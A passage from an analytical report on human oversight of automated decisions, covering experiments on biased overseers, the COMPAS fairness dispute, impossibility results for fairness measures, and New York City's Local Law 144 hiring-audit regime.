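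In the second row, overseers catch errors equally well in both groups, but one group still faces twice the risk because the software was unequal to begin with. In the third row the final rates are equal, but only because the agency corrects fewer mistakes for everyone else. Claimants born abroad are no better off than in the second row, and 232 people go without money they are entitled to, up from 136. Under a standard based only on the gap between groups, the third row would still score better. Requiring the agency to report each group's rate before and after review as well would reveal the added harm.

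### Experiments on overseers and discrimination

An early experiment suggested that people could use the same tool differently for different groups. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk assessment. Seeing the assessment tended to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect anyone.

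*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professional recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, after seeing their gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had completed, and lenders' pay on how much one of theirs had repaid.

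One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had.

Participants followed the two programs equally often, but neither very much. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The equal rates are therefore weak evidence that people can't tell a fair program from an unfair one. Better evidence is that participants rated the two programs about equally fair, despite having read how each one worked.

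The recommendations still had some effect on who got chosen. Without a program, participants slightly favoured women, who had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. With the fair program, this gap disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans. With the generic program, male participants came to favour men, and participants overall became less likely to choose Italians. The report is inconsistent about the generic program's overall effect on gender bias, describing less discrimination against men in its detailed results but a new bias against women in its summary.

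Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the same experiment, concludes that overseers overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced their choices about as much with a program as without one. The fair program did not restrain its users' biases, nor did it give them a more precise way to discriminate, which the researchers had feared.

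Many participants may not have regarded discrimination as an error. Asked whether it was acceptable in the experiment to choose by gender, they gave an average answer close to "rarely", not "never". They also had a financial reason to accept the generic program's advice. Recruiters who followed it every time would have hired people who completed 65 sums on average, compared with 61 for the fair program and 60 for their own choices. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Unlike the participants, however, a real recruiter might fear a lawsuit.

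Daish and colleagues tested whether telling overseers about an AI's bias makes them fairer. They asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole in cases where records showed whether the person later reoffended. The researchers altered the profiles so that race and sex had no connection with criminal history or reoffending. Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

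Daish and colleagues measured each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates and took the size of the gap, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell sharply when people saw the charts, and they conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, which could explain the whole fall.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average accuracy | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
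|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60% | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 59% | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 points | 14 points |

The last column gives the average gap for unbiased people who are right 60 per cent of the time. With only four Black and four white candidates, one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points, and because the measure ignores direction, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant. The calculation here suggests the effect is large enough to account for their result.

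They also report that the share of correct parole denials rose from 45 to 63 per cent. Small numbers probably distort this figure too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60 per cent of the time must as a group be right about more than half of their denials.

The charts could not have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation, because the researchers generated the bias figures at random and made the AI's recommendations right only half the time. Participants also found the tool harder to use with the charts, scoring it 65 out of 100 for usability, against 76 when they worked alone. A better test would have participants make the same number of decisions in every condition and use a system with a real bias.

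### Tools that flag unfair outputs

Biewer and colleagues propose a monitor that looks for unfair treatment of individuals while a system is running. For each real applicant, it invents others with somewhat different details, runs them through the same software, and searches for the one whose result differs most from what the chosen rule of similarity allows. It then gives the overseer a score:

(allowed difference − actual difference) / allowed difference

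A monitor score near 1 means the monitor found no worrying comparison, and a negative score means it found a violation. If the rule allows two claims to differ by 5 points and the software rates them 15 points apart, the monitor's score is (5 − 15) / 5, or −2.

In their worked example, a university uses software to score 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme, and the monitor flags three. One, Alexa, has a score low enough for rejection, but an invented applicant who is identical except for coming from the university ranked just below hers scores far higher. The overseer finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the lower-ranked one. Another flagged applicant, John, has an average score that his poor grades and test result don't justify, so the overseer rejects him. The third applicant's score was too high, but they would have gone through anyway.

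The monitor had no information about race, so the overseer had to recognise what the comparison might mean. It also gave the overseer a similar case with a different result, which an ordinary file lacks. But the example is invented, and Biewer and colleagues say that the tool still needs a suitable interface and tests with users. Its search can miss unfair treatment if it runs out of time, and it can raise false alarms by inventing applicants who could not exist. The tool cannot detect unfairness that arises before the software runs, for instance when a form records someone's foreign qualifications wrongly. Somebody also has to choose a suitable rule of similarity, which Biewer and colleagues describe as an open research problem.

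Other tools report on groups. Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard on which companies would publish several fairness measures each year, with filters for characteristics such as sex and age and a mark showing whether anyone had audited the figures. This would suit the person who monitors totals better than the person who reviews cases. If the agency told its case reviewers that the software wrongly refuses qualifying people born abroad twice as often as other qualifying people, they would have good reason to read those files more carefully. But a reviewer who reversed every refusal in that group would be wrong about nine times out of ten, because 968 of the 1,068 refusals are correct.

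The agency can also monitor how its overseers treat different groups of claimants. Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory to estimate how much evidence human reviewers require before they act on content from different groups. The agency could use this method to check whether an overseer requires stronger evidence to reverse a refusal when the claimant was born abroad, but it may have too few known errors to do so. If ten overseers shared the agency's claims equally, each would see about ten wrongful refusals of people born abroad. If one overseer corrected four of them and a colleague corrected six, the first might be biased, or the two might be equally able and differ only by chance.

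## Why do reasonable measures of a good decision disagree?

Two inspectors can measure the same overseer's work correctly and still disagree about whether it was good. They may be using different measures of fairness that mathematically cannot all be equal across groups, and more data will not change that. Experts may disagree about which decisions were wrong, though clearer rules may bring them closer together. Or an agency may have competing aims, such as accuracy and speed, in which case somebody has to decide which comes first.

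### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

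| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the software (later renamed equivant), relied on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right in both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica agreed that about 60 per cent of the higher-risk ratings were right in each group, but replied that the wrong ratings had hurt Black defendants more.

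The two sides disagreed about which rows mattered, not about what the rows contained. (There was a real mistake in the data, but it did not settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's method had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the predictive values but barely affects the error rates.)

### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

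*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that a tool with equal predictive value in two groups cannot also have equal error rates if the groups' base rates differ.

Suppose the benefits agency's software flags claims on which the stated income looks wrong. In a group of *N* claimants, a share *p* have misstated their income. The software misses a fraction of these, called the false negative rate (FNR), so it makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) correct flags.

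The predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is

*pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who stated their income correctly, (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels out, leaving

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

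If positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in two groups but prevalence differs, the false positive rate must also differ. Suppose half of self-employed claimants misstate their income, compared with 30 per cent of employees. If the software has a positive predictive value of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent for both groups, its false positive rate must be higher for self-employed claimants.

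| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income misstated | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (70% of those) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
| Income stated correctly | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 90 / 700 = 13% |

A self-employed person who fills in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to face an inquiry as an employee who does the same, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

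The formula also shows what would have happened if COMPAS had fully satisfied either side. If its predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants had matched those for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. If both groups had instead had COMPAS's overall false positive and false negative rates, a higher-risk rating would have been right 67 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 56 per cent for white defendants. That would have resolved ProPublica's complaint about error rates but deprived Northpointe of its defence.

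Which measure matters more depends partly on what the rating is used for. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to people rated higher risk. If a higher-risk rating added a year, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not be arrested again (12 months × the 21.4-percentage-point gap). Other ratings are used to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and people wrongly rated low risk have more reason to object to those because they miss out on the help.

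### How far the conflict reaches

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability, such as the risk of reoffending. They considered three conditions. Of the people in each group who score 30 per cent, 30 per cent should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups. People who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. This holds whether software or people assign the scores.

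Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, even if base rates are equal. If two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and fail one that isn't on it. This is a strict idea of fairness, though. If two groups differ in how many children they have, a benefit that depends on family size is supposed to reflect that.

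In practice, people rarely need measures to be exactly equal between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values can often all be close. They could keep the gap in each measure within 5 points when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20. On five real datasets, they looked at 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex, and only three had no solution.

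In the example, the self-employed and employees misstate their income at rates too different for this to work. Even if the agency uses the whole 5-point margin on predictive values and false negative rates (72.5 and 32.5 per cent for the self-employed, 67.5 and 27.5 for employees), the false positive rates are 26 per cent for the self-employed and 15 per cent for employees. If only 40 per cent of self-employed people misstated their income, the same adjustments would bring the rates to 17 and 15 per cent.

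These results call for caution for two reasons. Bell and colleagues used the known outcomes to check whether a suitable selection of people existed, which is much easier than building software that finds those people in advance. A margin of 5 percentage points is also generous when errors are uncommon. The agency's software would just pass, even though it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of qualifying claimants born abroad and 5 per cent of those born in the country.

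Another approach is to apply the two requirements at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the score's meaning the same in each group and equalise the error rates of the decisions based on it. This could suit an agency whose overseers see the score, but it works only with some scores, and the decisions would still have unequal predictive values. An agency could also settle for compatible measures. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, examined six common measures and found that at most three can hold at once.

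Better predictions reduce the conflict itself. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show this for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are accurate for the population as a whole. Unequal meaning of scores and unequal errors, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total, which they call the "total unfairness budget":

mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

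Halving the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the truth, halves the total across the different kinds of unfairness. On the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew when they made predictions less accurate. But the total can hide harm, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the fairness measures need not conflict when the outcome can take many values, such as the amount of a benefit.

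An overseer who works equally well in two groups can therefore pass one test and fail another. Suppose the overseer removes 60 per cent of the software's wrong flags in each group and leaves every correct flag alone. That leaves 60 wrong flags for the self-employed and 36 for employees. A flag is now right 85 per cent of the time in both groups, so the overseer passes a test of equal predictive value. But the false positive rate is 12 per cent for the self-employed and 5 per cent for employees, so the overseer fails a test of equal false positive rates. To bring the self-employed down to 5 per cent, the overseer would have to remove 83 per cent of their wrong flags, and the predictive values would then be unequal.

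### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

The calculations so far have assumed that everyone agrees which decisions are wrong, but *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with clinical training often disagree. The study replayed real hospital admissions and had AI systems recommend tests and treatment at each stage, using only what doctors could have known by then. An AI judge picked out the first serious error in each case. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds each rated the same 50 of these errors.

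| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Pairs who would agree if answers split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision contain an error? | 0.28 | 64% |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 | 58% |
| Was it unacceptable? | 0.04 | 52% |

Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Fleiss' version, which works for more than two raters, observed agreement is how often a pair of raters gives the same answer about the same case. Chance agreement is how often they would match if they answered at random but used each answer as often as the whole group did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. As an illustration, the last column of the table assumes that half of all answers were "yes". Two people guessing would then agree 50 per cent of the time, and a kappa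 of 0.16 would mean that pairs agreed 58 per cent of the time.

Kappa can mislead when one answer dominates. Suppose inspectors at the benefits agency call 95 per cent of decisions correct. Two of them would agree on 90.5 per cent of files by chance. If they agreed on 91 per cent, kappa would be only about 0.05. With evenly split answers, the same 91 per cent would give a kappa of 0.82. The 0.04 for unacceptable decisions could mean that the annotators were almost guessing, or that nearly all of them gave the same answer nearly every time. Kappa alone can't distinguish the two, so a standard that uses it should also require reporting the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

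The 0.28 for errors is harder to explain away. In the main study, panels of three annotators rated 150 of the AI judge's errors and confirmed 84, with senior physicians settling the larger disagreements. If the pilot answers split roughly the same way, pairs of annotators agreed on only about 65 per cent of cases.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues explain that clinicians differ over which omissions count, how long an action can wait, and when moderate harm becomes severe. These questions come up often because the most common failure in the hospital cases was leaving out something urgent. The annotators agreed much more about whether the final diagnosis was acceptable than about harm. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.63 for the diagnosis and 0.23 for harm.

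The choice of judge can therefore greatly change an overseer's hit rate. Suppose a doctor overrides 75 of the 150 decisions, including 60 of the 84 that the panels confirmed as errors. The doctor's hit rate is 50 per cent (75 / 150) by the AI judge's standard and 71 per cent (60 / 84) by the panels' standard. However, the panels' standard also makes the other 15 overrides false alarms.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Overseer A catches 300 of the agency's 500 errors, a hit rate of 60 per cent. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are plain mistakes, such as a wrong sum, and A catches 240 of them. The other 200 depend on judgement, for instance about whether two people live as a couple, and A catches 60. If inspectors counted only the errors they all agreed on, they might count just the plain mistakes, and A's hit rate would rise to 80 per cent without any change in A's work.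 They would also leave out the judgement cases, where claimants most need a careful reader.

### When a good decision has more than one aim

Even if people agreed on every error, they would still want oversight to do more than correct them. In the clinical study, correcting an error sometimes conflicted with keeping the patient safe. Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave the AI systems different kinds of feedback after an error. When the feedback explained the problem and the right action, the systems corrected 74 per cent of the errors at the next stage, compared with 25 per cent when it only told them to reconsider. But a new and potentially harmful problem followed within two stages in 30 per cent of cases after the explanation, compared with 20 per cent after the instruction to reconsider.

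Judged by errors corrected, the detailed feedback succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Judged by whether the error was gone, the next decision was defensible and no new danger followed, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. (An AI model drafted the corrections, so the figures don't show how well doctors would do.)

Speed conflicts with accuracy more directly. Ten overseers sharing the agency's 10,000 claims, at six minutes per claim, need two and a half working weeks. The 5,460 people whom the software has rightly granted a benefit may have to wait for a review that cannot improve their decisions. Halving the time to three minutes would halve the delay, but if the hit rate then fell from 60 to 45 per cent, 51 more people would go without money they are entitled to (187 wrongful refusals left instead of 136). Yet errors corrected per hour would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, so a manager who used that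 measure would conclude that oversight had improved.

Accuracy can also conflict with treating everyone the same. In the earlier example based on the teaching-video experiment, overseers left far fewer errors when they reviewed only the 1,000 claims on which the software was least confident. But their hit rate across all the errors fell from 44 to 35 per cent, and no person looked at the decisions on the other 9,000 claims. Some of those claimants might object to that even if the decision was right.

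Teodorescu and colleagues distinguish fairness in outcomes from fairness in the process, and cite earlier work suggesting that human oversight can support dignity and legitimacy. A hit rate measures only outcomes. Suppose an overseer phones 100 people before confirming the refusal of their claims. Ten mention something missing from the file, such as a job that has just ended, and the overseer grants their claims. An inspector who re-examines only the files would record ten false alarms, while one who investigates the claimants' circumstances would record ten hits. Neither would credit the overseer for the other 90 calls, although those claimants also had a chance to put their case to a person.

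Phoning everyone the software refuses would also take 1,460 hours at 20 minutes per call, more than the agency now spends reviewing all 10,000 claims.

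## What can a standard do when the measures disagree?

A standard can deal with conflicting measures in several ways, but somebody always has to decide which results matter most. If the standard leaves its thresholds blank, somebody else has to make that decision, often the organisation that the standard is supposed to check.

### Three arrangements at one agency

Suppose the benefits agency tries three ways of overseeing its 10,000 decisions. The gap in the table is the difference in wrongful refusal rates between qualifying claimants born abroad and those born in the country.

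| Arrangement | Errors left | Gap | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 390 | 6 points | 1,000 |
| Y | 430 | 2 points | 1,000 |
| Z | 360 | 5 points | 3,000 |

The software alone makes 500 errors, with a gap of 5 points. X, Y and Z all leave fewer errors, although X makes the gap slightly worse. X and Z would meet a limit of 400 errors, but only Y would meet a limit of 3 points on the gap. If the standard set both limits, none would pass, and the agency might have to let its caseworkers decide every claim by hand, which would produce 800 errors.

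Z is better than X on both measures, so the only reason to prefer X is that it takes 2,000 fewer hours. Z removes 30 more errors than X, so each additional error removed takes about 67 hours.

Choosing between X and Y is harder. The agency has 1,000 qualifying claimants born abroad, so if Y narrows the gap only by correcting more of their refusals, 40 of them get money they would not get under X. But Y leaves 40 more errors in total than X, so it must get 80 more of the other claims wrong.

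### Six ways to choose

| Option | Who makes the value judgement | What people can compare | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one measure | The standard's drafters | All organisations, on that measure | Neglect everything else |
| Set a limit on each of several measures | The drafters, limit by limit | Who passes, and each measure | Do just enough to pass each one |
| Weight the measures into one score | Whoever sets the weights | A single ranking | Offset a bad result with an easy gain elsewhere |
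| Publish several, with no threshold | Readers, such as job seekers, buyers and judges | Every measure, if everyone calculates it the same way | Choose flattering data, or claim to be exempt |
| Let the deployer choose and justify | The deployer | Very little | Choose a measure on which it already does well |
| Have legislators or affected people decide first | Legislators, or the people consulted | All organisations that the decision covers | Lobby over the wording |

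If the standard limited only the gap, the agency could keep X and pass by wrongly refusing another 144 qualifying people born in the country. That is 3 per cent of the 4,800 in that group, so the gap would fall from 6 points to 3. A second limit of 400 errors would prevent this, because the extra refusals would bring X's errors to 534. But separate limits can reject good arrangements. An arrangement with 401 errors and no gap would fail, while one with 400 errors and a 3-point gap would pass.

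A weighted score allows a strong result on one measure to make up for a weak one on another. The agency could convert everything into errors and add them up:

score = errors left + *a* × gap in points + *b* × (staff hours / 100)

Here *a* is the number of errors that one point of gap is worth, and *b* is the number that 100 staff hours are worth. A lower score is better.

| *a* | *b* | X | Y | Z | Best |
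|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 460 | 480 | 505 | X |
| 30 | 1 | 580 | 500 | 540 | Y |
| 10 | 1 | 460 | 460 | 440 | Z |

Each arrangement scores best under one set of weights, and the agency cannot tell from its data which set is right. A score published without its weights would hide the most important choice. The agency could also game the score once it knew the weights. With *a* at 10, it could let the gap grow by a point and still improve its score by catching 11 more small overpayments.

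Publishing several measures avoids that problem but gives readers a lot of work. Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard where users choose which fairness criteria to look at, and calculate that seven legally protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores. That figure seems too high, because it counts every order in which someone could apply seven filters, though the order makes no difference. Seven characteristics have 127 combinations, which gives 635 scores for the five fairness criteria defined in the paper, still more than most claimants would read.

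If deployers choose their own measure, an agency that uses X can set a limit on errors and argue that this protects public money, while an agency that uses Y can set a limit on the gap and argue that this protects equality. Both would pass, and the results wouldn't show which was doing better. Making agencies choose before they test would help, but a supplier that has sold the same software to ten agencies already has a good idea of which measure will suit its product.

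### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool, but the law sets no threshold that the audit results must meet.

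Local Law 144 does specify the measure. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no passing value, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

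The law depends on publicity to improve the tools. Job seekers are supposed to read the audits and avoid biased employers, who would then demand fairer software. This works only if people can find the audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

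Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit may have no tool that the law covers. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Their sample also came mostly from companies that hire graduates of one university, so it may not represent the city's employers.

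Publishing an audit can be riskier than withholding it. The fine for withholding is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, but a poor ratio could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reports that some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Published results are therefore probably better than typical ones.

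### Exempt because a person decides

Employers can also avoid the audit by describing their tools as less influential, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city considers a tool to do this if the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

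An employer that says it gives a candidate's score and interview equal weight meets none of these tests, so two employers can use identical software and only one need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer can exempt its tool from scrutiny by claiming to have human oversight, and nobody has to test the claim. This is a serious weakness, since the ICO's recruitment study gave reason to doubt such claims. A standard could require an employer that claims the exemption to show how often recruiters advance people whom the tool ranked low. This would test whether recruiters use their discretion, though it wouldn't prove that they chose well.

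### What the published ratios leave out

The published ratios are hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings could be true of the same tools. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are below 0.8, scattered at random, an audit with 30 ratios has about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰). A standard that adopted 0.8 as its threshold would have to specify whether every ratio must reach it.

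Missing data can change the result too. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 45 / 120, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios would have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

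The measure can fail to show a disparity in the employer's actual decisions. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 14 are men and six are women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 6 / 14, or 0.43.

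Auditors also have a lot of freedom over the data. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may leave out whole periods of past data if the audit discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". An employer may also rely on data pooled from other employers, so its audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. Some of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which treats every group alike, so the results provide no information about the tool.

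There was no official pass mark, so some auditors set their own. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Adding a threshold of 0.8 to the law would not have fixed these problems, and might have made some of them worse by giving employers another reason to use flattering data. Gerchick and colleagues instead recommend rules for the data and the calculation. Auditors would report disparities across the whole range of scores and show how much missing data could change the results. Employers would register a compliant audit with the city before using a tool.

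### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June that year and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If all 17 were real, the department's reviewers caught about 6 per cent of them.

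The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division, under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement should bring more audits, but the department still has no passing value to enforce.

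### What the drafts on bias require

International and European documents on bias mostly let organisations choose both the measure and the threshold. The contents list of ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) shows separate sections on equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. Readers can learn the options from it, but a list of options doesn't set a requirement that an organisation could fail to meet.

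ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of a technical specification, is more demanding. The organisation must set its error tolerances before it evaluates the system and justify them in writing. Any criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false negative rate. If the system works less well for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

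These rules would make it harder for the agency to try X, Y and Z and then choose a limit that its favourite had already passed, but different agencies' limits still would not be comparable. One agency could set a limit of 450 errors and another a limit of 350, and both would have followed the rules equally well if they set their limits in advance and explained why.

The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, is newer. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) dates it to November 2026 and says its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the clauses follow that wording, the companies' own specification will largely determine what counts as a fault. A claimant who wanted equal refusal rates would find little support in the standard if the specification required only that grants be equally reliable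 in each group.

The European draft on risk management also sets no threshold. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider could therefore follow both drafts while choosing its own pass mark.

### Should the threshold be in the standard?

There are good reasons to keep thresholds out of technical standards. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes bias and fairness as highly contested even in technical fields. A committee that set a limit of 3 points would be settling a political question without a vote from most of the people affected. Courts can also consider circumstances that a fixed number leaves out. Even the four-fifths rule lets an employer justify a low ratio, and a high ratio does not rule out discrimination.

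A number in a harmonised standard could even weaken claimants' position. If the standard accepted a gap of 3 points and the Commission cited it, authorities would have to presume that a provider with a gap of 2.9 met the requirements the standard covered. Companies would also have little reason to beat the limit.

The opposing argument is that a question left to the courts often goes unanswered. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can then defend its oversight after the fact as the best possible. A court can reject that defence, but only if someone sues, and a rejected applicant rarely has data on the other applicants. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed called the burden of proof impossible for a job seeker. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that handle discrimination complaints, lists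 ambiguity in thresholds among the open challenges for those bodies.

Vague rules are a problem for companies too. Teodorescu and colleagues argue that the AI Act's ambiguity exposes companies to legal liability and deters investment, and Langer and colleagues expect small firms without compliance departments to suffer most.

The argument against thresholds is convincing about who should set them, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else undefined. A committee of engineers and statisticians is well qualified to define a wrongful refusal, fix the sample size and prescribe how to treat missing data. Parliament, or a minister who answers to it, could then set the limit. New York's experience suggests settling the technical definitions first, because a limit on a badly defined ratio would mostly reward those who chose favourable data.

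This division of work fails if the legislature does not set the limit, and so far it has not done so in the AI Act. Until it does, a standard could at least require the agency to publish its figures for X, Y and Z together, including the two arrangements it rejected. If the agency chose X, claimants could then see that it had rejected an arrangement with a gap of 2 points.

### Choosing a measure in public

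Public consultation is the usual way to involve outsiders, and New York consulted repeatedly. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the department proposed its first rule in September 2022, held a hearing in November and revised the rule in December. The department held another hearing in January 2023, which it said led to further changes.

Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 written comments from the final round. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers. Most of the disagreement was about which tools the law should cover and how independent the auditors should be, rather than how unequal the results could be. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to escape the law. Companies wanted to keep the words, and the city did. One hiring platform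 wanted companies' internal teams to do the audits, but the city kept the requirement for an independent auditor. Some employers later used another of their own departments anyway.

The comments came from 13 civil society groups, seven developers of hiring tools and six employment law firms, among others. Trade unions were poorly represented, and only a few comments discussed in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers. Open invitations tend to attract people who already follow the subject and have time to reply.

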